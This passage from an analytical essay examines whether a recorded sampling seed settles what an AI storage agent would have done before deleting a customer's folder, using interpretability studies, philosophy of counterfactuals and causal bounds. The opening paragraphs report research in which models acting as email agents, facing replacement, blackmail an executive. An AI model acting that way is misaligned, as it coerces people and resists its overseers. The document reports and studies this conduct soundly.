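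A model may also drop an idea at one point and return to it later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled until an idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. In their test scenario, a model working as an email agent learns that it is about to be replaced and can blackmail the executive responsible. For each of four models, they took 20 responses that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the outcome (KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Keeping only the runs in which an idea never returns may also select runs that were already heading toward a different outcome, so these figures may not measure the effect of the idea alone.

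Macar and colleagues also found that sentences written by someone else often have little effect on what a model does. Inserting a doubt or ethical objection changed the blackmail rate little, whether it was handwritten or taken from another run. When the researchers resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with that meaning, the effect was larger, and for some kinds of sentence the blackmail stopped entirely. Investigators who want to know whether a moment of doubt would have saved the folder should therefore not write the doubt themselves. This matters less for the warning, which was always supposed to come from outside the model.

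*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measures a step's importance differently. It defines a step's advantage as the probability of the original answer after the step minus the probability just before it, when the model could still write anything, including the same step. Suppose the storage agent writes "this folder looks unused" in 95 percent of runs, and deletes the folder in 52 percent of those runs and 12 percent of the others. It deletes the folder in 50 percent of runs overall, so the sentence has an advantage of only 2 percentage points. Yet replacing the sentence with something different lowers the deletion rate by 40 points, so the deletion depends on the sentence far more than the small change in the forecast suggests.

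The second figure is harder to estimate because only about five of 100 fresh continuations would leave the sentence out. Du and colleagues criticise the measure in *Thought Anchors* for becoming unreliable in such cases. They also object that KL divergence counts shifts between answers unrelated to the one under study.

Using 50 continuations per step, Du and colleagues found that only 1.8 percent of steps clearly changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points in solutions by a small model with its extended reasoning switched off. The wording of a step is a poor guide to its importance. In one geometry solution, a sentence about a possible error in the problem setup had no effect, while a similar one about the coordinates of a point raised the probability of the final answer from about 52 to 94 percent. AI judges that read the reasoning were poor at finding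 the important steps. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed.

Two other papers help explain why most single steps have little effect. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), models could often recover the answer from the remaining steps after one step was changed or deleted. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often settle on an answer in a single step well before their reasoning ends, and that later steps leave its probability unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent with almost no loss of accuracy. If the storage agent settled on deletion early, resampling only its last few sentences would make the deletion look inevitable, even if a different sentence earlier on could have prevented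 it.

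## Whether a recorded seed makes the counterfactual determinate

With the stored Gumbel numbers, a re-run of the storage agent gives one answer: if the warning had been in its context, the agent would have asked the owner. Treating that answer as a fact about the night of the incident takes an argument with three premises:

1. The agent's action is a fixed function of its context and its noise.
2. On that night, the noise had a definite value.
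3. Adding the warning would have left that value the same.

If all three premises are true, only one action is compatible with the warning being there, so the counterfactual has one correct answer. None of the premises involves a record, so the counterfactual would have been just as determinate if the operator had thrown away the generator state. The recorded seed makes the answer identifiable, because without it nobody could have worked the answer out.

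Whether the action is a fixed function is an engineering question that source code and an exact replay can largely settle, as long as one counts the batch on a shared server as part of the noise. The premises about the noise, however, resemble claims about coins and people that philosophers and theologians have disputed since the sixteenth century.

### Shuffled decks and card machines

A pseudo-random generator is a poor candidate for a chance process, because once its state is set, the chance of any particular next number is zero or one. Chance may have played a role earlier if the operating system generated the seed from electrical noise, but a seed chosen before the request arrived was already fixed when the agent read its context.

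*Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism* (Phillips 2007) compares two poker games in which Doyle holds the three and five of clubs and folds. The next three cards, which all players share, are the ace, two and four of clubs, and would have given Doyle an unbeatable hand. In the first game, the cards come from a shuffled deck and are already on top when Doyle folds, so Doyle is right to think that staying in would have won. In the second, a machine produces the cards by a truly indeterministic process at a fixed time after betting begins. Phillips argues that Doyle can then say only that staying in would have won if the same cards had come up.

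A seed works like the shuffled deck, while a server that takes each random number from a hardware device when it needs one works like the card machine, if the device's physical process is indeterministic. The operator can still record the hardware numbers and re-run the program with them as exactly as with a seed. That re-run shows what the program does with those numbers, but not whether the agent would have received them if the warning had been there.

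Re-runs have the opposite role in an argument about free will by the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, which Buchak's *Free Acts and Chance* sets out and criticises. Alice is deciding whether to lie, and neither the past nor the laws of nature determine her choice. Many times over, God returns the universe to the moment before the choice and lets events run on. Alice lies in some replays and tells the truth in others, and the share of lies settles at, say, 30 percent. Van Inwagen concludes that her actual choice was as much a matter of chance as the toss of a biased coin, and therefore was not free.

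If God rolled back a storage server with a seeded generator, the agent would delete the folder every time, because the rollback would also restore the generator's state. Resampling the agent, which produces a deletion in half of the runs, is not a rollback in van Inwagen's sense. With hardware randomness, a rollback could end differently, but only if it went back to before the draw.

Buchak objects that van Inwagen cannot simply assume that the share of lies would settle. The law of large numbers applies only if each replay has the same fixed chance of a lie, which is what the argument is supposed to prove. Alice might lie once, tell the truth nine times, lie 90 times, tell the truth 900 times and so on. The share of lies would be 91 percent after 100 replays and 9 percent after 1,000, and it would never settle. The agent does not have this problem, because the model computes a probability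 of 0.5 for deleting and each replay uses a fresh, independent draw with that probability.

### Chance and the word "would"

If nothing had fixed the agent's draw, Hájek would deny that the agent would have asked the owner. Hájek's *Most Counterfactuals are False* considers a coin that nobody ever tosses and argues, under the slogan "chanciness undermines wouldiness", that "if the coin were tossed, it would land heads" is false because there is no particular way a chance process would turn out.

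Even a very high chance of an outcome does not make it true that the outcome would happen. Suppose a coin has a 0.999999 chance of landing heads, and someone infers that it would land heads if tossed. The same inference applies to every toss in a series of 100 million, so the coin would land heads every time. But the chance of that is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so by the same reasoning the coin would not land heads every time. Hájek concludes from this contradiction that no chance short of certainty is enough. If an agent's draws are chance events and it asks the owner 999,999 times in a million, it would have had a very high chance of asking, but it is false that it would have asked.

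Other philosophers reach different verdicts, and much of the disagreement is about a principle called conditional excluded middle. It holds that for any supposition and any outcome, either the outcome would have followed or it would not have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* traces the dispute to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, who both evaluated counterfactuals by looking at the possible worlds most similar to ours. Lewis allowed worlds to tie for most similar. If the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they might both have been Italian or both French. Since neither world is closer to ours, Lewis held that neither "they would both have been Italian" nor "they would both have been French" is true. Stalnaker replied that similarity is vague, and that every way of making it precise makes one of the two claims true, although nothing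 determines which.

One argument for Stalnaker's side comes from probability. Most people say there is a 50 percent probability that an untossed fair coin would have landed heads if tossed, and the same for tails. The two claims cannot both be true, so their probabilities add up to 100 percent, and the probability that neither is true is zero. Similarly, someone who gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 that the agent would have asked, archived or deleted has assumed that one of the three claims is true.

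Kocurek argues in *Does Chance Undermine Would?* that Hájek has shown less than he thinks. A claim about tomorrow's coin toss is unsettled today, but that does not make it false, and Kocurek holds that chancy counterfactuals are unsettled in the same way. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, goes further and proposes that the world contains basic facts about what would have happened, called counterfacts, which the ordinary facts do not determine. A counterfact would settle whether the untossed coin would have landed heads, although nobody could observe the counterfact directly.

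The dispute mostly disappears once the function, the context and the noise are all fixed, because only one outcome is then possible, with no tie or unsettled chance. Stefánsson has to postulate a fact to settle the coin case, but for the agent that fact is an ordinary number in a file.

Hájek could still object that a chip has some tiny chance of misfiring. Investigators can avoid this objection by asking what would have happened if the computer had correctly run this program on this input and noise. That antecedent guarantees the outcome, and Hájek exempts counterfactuals of this kind.

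Another of Hájek's objections still applies when the seed is recorded, because it concerns imprecision, not chance. Stefánsson illustrates it with someone putting away a plate. "If you had dropped it, it would have fallen to the floor" seems true, but there are many ways to drop a plate, including letting go with one hand and catching it with the other. "If the warning had been in the context" likewise covers many possible texts. Suppose a weaker wording had moved the probabilities only to 0.25 for asking, 0.3 for archiving and 0.45 for deleting. With the stored Gumbel numbers, the sums would be −0.89, −1.40 and −0.70, and the agent would still delete the folder.

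The investigators therefore need the exact text that the faulty software dropped. They can probably recover it here, because the warning is still on record and the repaired software shows where and in what format it would have appeared. A question such as "What if the agent had been more careful?" does not specify a text, and a seed does not make the question more precise.

### Whether the warning would have changed the draw

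The premise that the noise would have stayed the same resembles a claim about the coin in the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser's well-known example. Someone declines to bet on heads while an indeterministic coin is in the air, and the coin lands heads. Most people think the person would have won by betting, because the bet would not have affected the coin.

Structural causal models yield the same result. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* describes a model with one equation, in which winning equals the bet multiplied by the coin, and each variable is 0 or 1. In the actual case, the bet is 0 and the coin is 1, so setting the bet to 1 and leaving the coin alone makes winning equal to 1. Pearl's three steps also keep the noise of the actual case, so anyone who uses them has already accepted Morgenbesser's judgment.

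Michael Slote, who published the example in 1978, suggested that the popular verdict may be wrong and that the coin might have come up differently. Phillips agrees, arguing that in an indeterministic world, keeping all the causes the same keeps only the probabilities the same, and that people overlook this because they are used to thinking deterministically. Beckers similarly argues that a changed prompt puts every token draw in a new situation.

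Dorothy Edgington pointed out an odd consequence of this position. Suppose your rival wins a lottery with a one in a million chance. If Slote is right, your rival would almost certainly have lost had you scratched your nose a minute earlier. Phillips accepts that this counterfactual is true and says only that nobody would have any use for it.

In *Morgenbesser's Coin*, Loewenstein examines Arif Ahmed's defence of the popular verdict, the only explicit one she knows of. Ahmed's defence rests on the principle that if one event makes no difference to another, the second would still have occurred without the first. Phillips replies in *Stuck in the closet* that the obvious reason to believe this principle is determinism. Loewenstein adds that the principle would seem true in daily life even if it were false, because most everyday events have chances so close to one that we don't notice the element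 of chance.

She also describes a case that poses a problem for the principle. Susan presses a button, which sends a photon randomly through one of two slits, and the coin lands heads. If Lucky had pressed the button instead, the coin might well have landed tails. Yet who presses the button has no influence on how the coin lands, so a rule that keeps every causally independent fact the same would imply that the coin would still have landed heads. Jonathan Bennett's theory avoids this result by keeping an outcome only if the same causal chain would have led to it. Lucky's press would have started a new chain, whereas a bet doesn't change Susan's chain. Loewenstein calls this ad hoc, since nothing in either chain determines which slit the photon enters.

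Bennett's distinction is still useful for a server that gets its random numbers from a hardware device. A longer context takes longer to process, so with the warning the server would have requested the numbers slightly later, and the device would have measured different noise. This is more like Lucky pressing the button than like a late bet. Even someone who accepts Morgenbesser's verdict should therefore doubt that the agent would have received the recorded numbers.

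Goodsell (2021), in *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin*, gives a more general argument against the popular verdict. Goodsell imagines infinitely many isolated coins that all happen to land heads. A pattern is normal if it has infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails. Morgenbesser's reasoning implies that if all the coins but one had landed in a normal pattern, the remaining coin would still have landed heads. But one coin cannot affect whether an infinite pattern is normal, so supposing that the others had landed in a normal pattern is equivalent to supposing that all the coins had. The same reasoning applies to every coin, so if all the coins had landed in a normal pattern, each of them would have landed heads. This is impossible because a normal pattern contains tails.

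This argument depends on the principle that equivalent suppositions have the same consequences. Most theories accept it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion that casts some doubt on it. In the experiment, a light is on whenever two switches are in the same position, and both are currently up. People readily accept that the light would be off "if switch A or switch B were down". They are much less willing to accept that it would be off "if switch A and switch B were not both up", although the two suppositions are logically equivalent. The investigators can avoid this dispute by supposing an exact text rather than a loose pattern that many texts could satisfy.

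With a seeded generator, they can avoid the dispute over Morgenbesser's coin as well. Phillips and Loewenstein both accept that the coin would have landed the same way if the process were deterministic and the bet had no influence on it. What remains is to check whether the warning could have influenced the random numbers, which depends on how the server produces them:

| Source of the noise | Effect of adding the warning | What a re-run can establish |
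|---|---|---|
| Generator with a fixed seed for each request | None | What the agent would have done |
| Numbers computed from a secret key and nearby text | May change them in a known way | What the agent would have done, if investigators have the key |
| Generator seeded from the clock or shared between requests | May change them through timing | What the agent would have done, if investigators can reconstruct the timing |
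| Hardware numbers set aside before the request arrived | None | What the agent would have done, if the operator kept the numbers |
| Hardware numbers drawn when needed | Probably different numbers | What the program does with the recorded numbers |

A recorded seed may not be enough to settle the counterfactual if the agent shares a random number generator with other requests, even though the generator is deterministic. If a longer context delays the agent's first token, another customer's request may use the number that the agent would have used. The counterfactual may still be determinate, but the answer then depends on the timing of the whole server, which the seed does not record.

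The third premise is stronger than it needs to be. The noise may change with the text, as keyed numbers do, as long as the program and the stored key determine the new values. Noise that follows token position satisfies the premise as it stands, since the list of numbers stays the same even if an extra word moves the action to a later position in the list.

### What a re-run confirms

Dawid objected to the fatalism of counterfactuals. He also objected that nobody can test them, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

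An engineer who has the stored program can observe both outcomes by running the agent with and without the warning on the same noise. Repeating this for many seeds gives the frequency of each pair of actions. Under the Gumbel-max rule, for example, the agent should delete the folder both times for 30 percent of seeds. If the engineer measures 10 percent instead, either the server uses some other rule or the engineer has made a mistake. Claims about how this policy responds to the warning on fixed noise are therefore as testable as any other claim about software.

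Hájek notes that events eventually make a prediction true or false, but never do so for a counterfactual. A re-run does not change this, because it shows how the program behaves now, on noise that the investigators supply. It confirms what the agent would have done on the night of the incident only if the noise would have been the same. The re-run cannot support that premise, because the investigators put the old noise in themselves. Replaying numbers that hardware had drawn on demand would give an equally definite result, even though the agent would probably not have received those numbers if the situation had been different.

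Evidence for the premise has to come from elsewhere. Engineers can read the code that seeds the generator. They can also send the server pairs of requests, with and without some extra text, and check whether the random numbers for the response stay the same. The results apply to the night of the incident if the software and its settings have not changed since. Dawid's objection then has little force against a seeded agent, but it still holds against on-demand hardware noise, because no test can show which number a device would have returned at a moment when nobody requested one.

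### Whether the answer is about the agent

If all three premises hold, the agent would have asked the owner. That still leaves open whether we have learned anything about the agent or only about its random numbers.

Adams (1977) raises a similar question about people in *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil*. In the first book of Samuel, David asks God whether Saul will attack the city of Keilah, learns that he will, and leaves, so Saul never besieges it. Jesuit theologians in the late sixteenth century took the story to show that God knows what any free person would do in any situation. Adams cannot see what would make it true that Saul would have besieged Keilah if David had stayed. The claim cannot correspond to an actual siege, because none took place. Saul's intentions and character made a siege likely, but a free person can act out of character. Adams concludes that, at most, it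 is true that Saul would *probably* have besieged Keilah.

Like Saul's character, the agent's policy supports only claims about what the agent would probably have done. The Jesuit Luis de Molina tried to explain God's knowledge by saying that God understands people more than completely. Francisco Suárez, another Jesuit, replied that nobody can understand more about a thing than there is to understand. Similarly, however well researchers understand the agent's weights, they will find only probabilities there, because the weights don't contain the seed.

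Suárez proposed that each possible person simply has the property of being someone who would act in a certain way in a certain situation. Adams has no idea what such a property could be. In the agent's case, the noise plays the role of this property and is not mysterious. But it seems odd to count a randomly generated number as part of what the agent is like.

Hartman makes the oddity clearer in *Counterfactuals of Freedom and the Luck Objection to Libertarianism*. If there are facts of the kind Suárez wanted, van Inwagen's Alice makes the same choice in every replay. But she might choose differently in a situation that differs only in something irrelevant, such as a swerve of dust before the Big Bang. Hartman imagines a bank of monitors showing many such situations, with Alice telling the truth on some and lying on others. Her choice then looks as much a matter of chance as it did in the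 original replays. If each monitor instead showed the storage agent with the same weights and context, no warning, and a different seed, half of them would show a deletion.

Like the inverse-transform rule, the Gumbel-max rule can give a different counterfactual outcome for the same seed if the vocabulary is reordered. Its counterfactual *probabilities* are the same in any order, but the generator produces its numbers one after another, and the order of the vocabulary determines which token gets which number. Suppose another company runs a copy of the agent that is identical except that it numbers the three actions in reverse. The same stored numbers, 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, now go to deleting, archiving and asking. Without the warning, the sums for these actions are −0.19, −1.40 and −1.51, so this copy deletes the folder, as the original does. With the warning, the sums are −0.70, −1.40 and −0.82,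 so the copy still deletes the folder, whereas the original asks the owner.

The two copies have the same probabilities in every context, so nobody could tell them apart over many runs, and calling one more responsive to warnings would be absurd. If "the agent" means its policy, this is a strong reason to say that only the probabilities are about the agent. A company deciding whether to keep using the agent should look at the fall in the deletion rate from 0.5 to 0.3 and ignore what one seed would have done.

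The counterfactual can still have an answer. The two companies ran different programs, and with the warning one customer would have kept the folder, at least until the owner replied, while the other would have lost it. The numbering of tokens is an arbitrary cause, but so is a patch of ice that makes one car skid and not another, and we still think there is a fact about what would have happened on a dry road.

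Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard developed a logic that evaluates a conditional by holding some of a program's variables at the supposed values, running the program and checking the result. A deterministic program that always finishes has exactly one result, so for such programs either the "would" conditional or the "would not" conditional is true, as Stalnaker thought. Which one is true depends on the program as written, including details that don't affect its long-run statistics.

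The implemented mechanism therefore determines the answer to the question about the customer's folder. That answer is about the whole running system, including the sampler, the generator and the batch. "The agent would have asked the owner" is acceptable shorthand, provided nobody reads it as praise for the agent or as proof that the warning was a good safeguard.

The gap between asking and deleting was too wide here for a rounding error to change the answer. If one could have changed it, the useful finding would have been that the two actions were practically tied.

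## What the world would have done in reply

A re-run can show that the agent would have asked the owner or archived the folder, but the customer wants to know whether the data would still exist. That depends on the environment's equation, f_S, and its noise, U_S. Nobody has all of f_S as a program, since part of it is how people behave, and there is no generator state that would reproduce U_S.

People's reactions are particularly hard to determine because they depend on what people see. An owner who gets a notice of deletion may restore the folder within minutes, but leave a notice of archiving unread. The records of the actual night do not show how people would have responded to a different action.

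### When the action stays the same

Investigators don't need to know f_S if the agent would have deleted the folder even with the warning, as it did under the inverse-transform rule that listed deleting second, with u at 0.62. The storage system would then get the same command in the same state with the same noise, so the customer would still lose the data. Setting a variable to the value it already had changes nothing, a principle that Tian and Pearl (2013) call the consistency condition in *Probabilities of Causation*. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, prove a matching result for systems that move at random between states. In every model that fits the data, repeating the observed action in the observed state leads to the observed next state with probability 1.

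This holds only if the warning reached nothing except the agent. If a monitoring program reads the agent's reasoning and blocks deletions when the text mentions a warning, the same command could have had a different result. The warning could also have delayed the command long enough for a backup to finish. Investigators should therefore compare everything that left the agent in the two runs, including messages, logs that other programs read, and the time of each command.

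### A range for the probability of necessity

Suppose the agent would have archived the folder instead of deleting it. The probability of necessity is the probability that the customer would then have kept the data, given that the agent deleted the folder and the customer lost the data. In tests on similar folders, data were lost in 60 percent of cases after deletion and 40 percent after archiving. Some deleted folders survive in a backup, and the archive erases folders that nobody claims within a month.

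Assume that the action is unconfounded, meaning that whatever determines how a folder would fare under each action has no connection with which action the agent takes. Let s be the share of folders that would be lost either way. A share 0.6 − s would be lost only if deleted, and a share 0.4 − s only if archived. The rest, which also comes to s, would survive either way. Among the folders that deletion destroys, the fraction that archiving would have saved is

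probability of necessity = (0.6 − s) / 0.6

No share can be negative, so s lies between 0 and 0.4, and the probability of necessity lies between one third and 1. In general, if the loss rate is a after deletion and b after archiving,

max(0, a − b) / a ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(a, 1 − b) / a

The loss rates of 0.8 and 0.3 add up to 1.1, so at least a tenth of folders would be lost either way. The range is then 0.625 to 0.875. Tian and Pearl prove that these bounds are sharp, so narrowing them requires more data or another assumption.

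The range for the first pair of rates is wide because both actions have very uncertain results. If deletion destroyed the data 99 percent of the time and archiving 1 percent of the time, the probability of necessity would be at least about 0.99. In a nearly deterministic environment, investigators can almost settle the question without any record of the noise.

### Two models at the ends of the range

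To see how the same loss rates can fit such different answers, suppose that one of five equally likely conditions held on the night of the incident.

| Condition | Overlapping failures: deleted | Overlapping failures: archived | Separate failures: deleted | Separate failures: archived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lost | lost | lost | kept |
| 2 | lost | lost | lost | kept |
| 3 | lost | kept | lost | kept |
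| 4 | kept | kept | kept | lost |
| 5 | kept | kept | kept | lost |

In both models, deletion loses the data in three of the five conditions and archiving loses it in two. The customer lost the data after a deletion, so the condition was 1, 2 or 3. If failures overlap, archiving would have saved the data only in condition 3, which gives a probability of one third. If failures are separate, archiving would have saved the data in all three.

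Failures might overlap if archived and deleted folders rely on the same backup and the archive just adds another copy that sometimes survives. In the model with separate failures, the archive fails only on nights when the backup of deleted folders works, which would be an odd coincidence. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the probability of necessity is 0.6, because archiving keeps the data 60 percent of the time whether or not deletion would have destroyed them.

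Like the two models of the coin, these models predict the same results for every trial in which some folders are deleted and others archived, so no such trial can show which is right.

### Monotonicity

Monotonicity here is the assumption that archiving never causes a loss that deletion would have avoided. The share lost only through archiving, 0.4 − s, is then zero, so s is 0.4 and the probability of necessity is one third. With loss rates of 0.8 for deletion and 0.3 for archiving, the probability is 0.625. Under monotonicity, the probability of necessity always equals its lower bound, (a − b) / a, when deletion is the riskier action.

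Monotonicity is an assumption in favour of archiving, yet it makes the deletion look less important. The archive still loses 40 percent of folders, and under monotonicity deletion would have destroyed all of these too. This leaves fewer folders that archiving could have saved.

*Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) classifies the share that monotonicity sets to zero as something that must be assumed, because no trial can measure it. The assumption has to be justified by knowledge of how the system works. If archiving means copying the folder and then running the ordinary deletion routine, monotonicity is credible, because every way of recovering a deleted folder still exists after archiving. Monotonicity is not credible if only deletion moves the folder to a recycle bin. It also fails if owners act on deletion notices but ignore archive notices, even when the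 software alone would satisfy it.

Data can sometimes refute monotonicity. If it holds, no mixture of deleting and archiving loses fewer folders than archiving them all. Suppose the agent chooses between the two actions in ordinary operation and loses only 30 percent of a comparable set of folders. Deleting must then have spared some folders that archiving would have lost, so monotonicity is false. A loss rate between 40 and 60 percent would be consistent with monotonicity but would not confirm it.

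Vlontzos and colleagues extend the idea to more than two actions and outcomes with a condition called counterfactual ordering. Someone has to rank the actions, for example from asking to deleting, and the outcomes, for example from no files lost to all files lost. If the average effects follow the ranking, the condition implies that a milder action could not have led to a worse outcome than the one that occurred. Vlontzos and colleagues leave it to the analyst to judge whether the condition is reasonable in a given field.

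### Other data that change the range

Information about the particular folder can narrow the range without monotonicity. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows this for measurements taken alongside the main data. Suppose half of the test folders had a recent backup, and 30 percent of these were lost after either action. Among the others, 90 percent were lost after deletion and 50 percent after archiving. The overall rates are still 60 and 40 percent. But if the customer's folder had no recent backup, the probability of necessity now lies between 0.44 and 0.56, instead of between one third and 1. A single line in a backup log can therefore narrow the range more than thousands of further trials would.

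The assumption that the action is unconfounded also matters. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a patient who died after taking a drug. In a randomized experiment, 16 of 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it. Outside the experiment, where patients chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died.

The experiment implies that 28 of these 2,000 self-selecting patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug. Since 28 non-users did die, none of the users would have died without the drug, so it killed the two users who died. The probability of necessity is therefore 1. The formula for an unconfounded and monotonic cause would give 0.125 from the experimental data alone, which could not show that terminally ill patients avoided the drug.

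A storage agent can create the same problem if it mostly deletes folders that have good backups. Comparing its past deletions with its past archivings would then make deletion look safer than it is. The sampler partly solves this. When two folders give the agent the same context and only the token draw separates the actions, the draw works like random assignment in a trial. But this requires enough cases with matching contexts, and noise that is independent of the state of the storage.

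The range also depends on what the agent would have done instead. If it would have asked the owner, investigators need the loss rate after asking, not after archiving. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves that a single formula gives the tightest possible bounds for any number of actions and outcomes, so investigators don't have to reduce the agent's options to two.

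### Many actions in a row

Agents usually take several actions, each in a state that depends on earlier actions. A common model is a Markov decision process, which specifies the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

Oberst and Sontag apply the Gumbel-max rule to processes in the world, such as a patient's illness. They have to assume that the illness follows this rule, whereas an engineer can read the code to see which rule the agent's sampler uses.

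Oberst and Sontag tested their method on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the model, then used it to learn a new treatment policy. By standard estimates, the new policy was better than the one used to treat the patients, but it was actually worse. The counterfactual analysis was equally optimistic overall, but it identified the patients, about 10 percent of the total, who had died and whom the new policy would supposedly have saved. In one such case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because it did not include glucose. A precise account of what would have happened to one patient can therefore rest on a badly wrong f_S, although here it also helped expose the error.

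In that example, the counterfactual histories match the real one until the first treatment that differs, which follows from applying the unchanged-action result at each step. For the storage agent, everything before the first changed action is therefore settled, and the uncertainty starts with the environment's reply to that action.

Lally and colleagues compute bounds over all compatible mechanisms instead of choosing one. With only four states and three actions, there are 4¹², or nearly 17 million, ways to assign a next state to every combination of state and action, and a model can spread its probability over these in any way that fits the data. They prove that short formulas can replace the search through these possibilities, which made their method 4 to 251 times faster than the Gumbel-max calculation.

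One of their examples has three states, numbered 0 to 2, and a single action. The system was in state 0 and moved to state 1, which had a probability of 0.4. From state 1, it moves to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability that it would have moved to either of those states, had it been in state 1 instead, can be anything from 0 to 1. The Gumbel-max rule gives 0.35 for state 0 and 0.65 for state 2.

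Ranges like this soon become useless over several steps. If we know only that the data survive each of three steps with a probability of at least 0.5, the probability that they survive all three may be as low as 0.125. Lally and colleagues therefore add two assumptions, counterfactual stability and what they call counterfactual monotonicity, which differs from the monotonicity discussed above. The second assumption is that observing an outcome cannot make that outcome less likely under the alternative than it ordinarily is, and that an outcome that was possible but did not occur cannot become more likely. In the three-state example, the two assumptions give exactly 0.4 and 0.6.

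In the storage case, the new assumption means that when a loss follows deletion, the chance that archiving would also have led to a loss is at least the ordinary 40 percent. The formulas then put the probability of necessity between one third and 0.6. They apply stability only to the outcome that occurred. If stability also had to hold for the nights when a deleted folder survived, ordinary monotonicity would follow, and the probability of necessity would be exactly one third.

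Lally and colleagues tested their bounds in five environments. They also used the bounds to choose actions that do as well as possible under the least favourable compatible model, and compared these actions with those chosen under the Gumbel-max rule.

| Environment | Average width of bounds, both assumptions | Average width, no assumptions | Worst-case reward, actions chosen from bounds | Worst-case reward, Gumbel-max |
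|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation, more predictable | 0.08 | 0.10 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid navigation, less predictable | 0.55 | 0.65 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen lake navigation | 0.31 | 0.36 | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft control | 0.18 | 0.19 | −99 | −221 |

The width depends much more on how predictable the environment is than on the assumptions. One method is designed for the worst case and the other is not, so comparing their rewards is less informative than it looks. For one simulated sepsis patient, the Gumbel-max actions did better on average. Still, the gaps show how much can depend on a mechanism that nobody has observed.

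These results assume that the transition probabilities are known. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) also covers the case where they are estimated from a limited number of recorded runs. In the predictable grid, the average bounds on the reward of an alternative policy were 183 to 398 with 10,000 recorded runs, 241 to 389 with a million, and still 249 to 387 with exact probabilities. More data can remove only the uncertainty that comes from estimating the probabilities, and almost none of that was left after a million runs.

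Lally and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of changed actions that would have achieved a better result under every compatible model. In one grid run that ended in a fire, changing one action was enough to avoid the fire on most counterfactual paths, but reaching the goal took two. The Gumbel-max rule often underestimated this number. An investigator who relied on it might conclude that one different decision would have prevented an accident, when two would have been needed under an equally well-supported model.

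### When the noise can be recovered

Under some conditions, an observed outcome reveals the environment's noise, and the counterfactual then has a single answer. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) studies mechanisms in which each value of the noise gives a different outcome when the causes are held fixed. If the noise is also independent of the causes, and increasing it always moves the outcome in the same direction, ordinary data are enough to identify the counterfactual.

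Suppose the outcome is the number of hours it takes to restore a folder, and the restoration after the deletion took longer than 80 percent of such restorations. Under these conditions, the case would have had the same rank among restorations after archiving, so investigators only have to look up the 80th percentile of those restoration times.

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, show that the same data can fit different counterfactuals when the outcome may rise with the noise under treatment and fall with it otherwise. Let the noise U be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the outcome with treatment equal U. Without treatment, one model sets the outcome to U − 1 and another sets it to −U. Both produce uniform outcomes between −1 and 0. For an untreated person with an outcome of −0.2, the first model implies an outcome of 0.8 with treatment,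 and the second implies 0.2. A neural network trained to match the data could learn either model. The paper also proves that counterfactuals are not identifiable in general when the noise has more than one dimension.

*Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (Chen and Du, 2025) generalizes several of the positive results. It gives conditions under which all models that fit the data agree on every counterfactual, even if they represent the noise differently.

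Researchers dispute how often real systems meet such conditions. Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification of Continuous Outcomes with a Curvature Sensitivity Model*, call the requirement of a single monotonic noise source unrealistic, because an outcome such as cancer depends on many factors, such as genes, diet and exposure to hazards. They prove that without this requirement, the bounds on an expected counterfactual outcome can be completely uninformative, even for smooth mechanisms. They propose instead to limit how sharply the mechanism's curves may bend. A limit of zero restores the single answer, and looser limits give wider ranges.

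The objection applies to the storage system too, where backups, disks and people all contribute noise. Even without that objection, the recovery results would be of little use when the only outcomes are loss and no loss. A one-to-one mechanism that always works in the same direction would then give deletion and archiving the same loss rate, but here the rates are 0.6 and 0.4.

### From a simulator to a person

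Investigators can sometimes do better than bounds by re-running part of the environment. How much better depends on what the agent was acting on.

A simulator with a stored seed is the environment most like the agent's own policy, because f_S is then a program. Investigators can delete the folder in one run, archive it in another, and see which row of the five-condition table applies. But the noise has to stay attached to the right events, and a single extra draw can shift all the later ones. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* suggests testing for this with a simulated vaccine that has zero efficacy. The vaccine should not change the epidemic, but the simulator draws a random number for each recipient to decide whether it worked, and these extra draws can change who falls ill later. A similar test for a storage simulator would add a harmless action that draws a random number, then check whether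 any folder's fate changes. A change would prove that the noise is misaligned, though it could be misaligned even if nothing changes.

Even a perfectly aligned simulator establishes only what would have happened in the simulator. If the incident happened on a real storage system, the simulator's f_S is still a hypothesis about that system.

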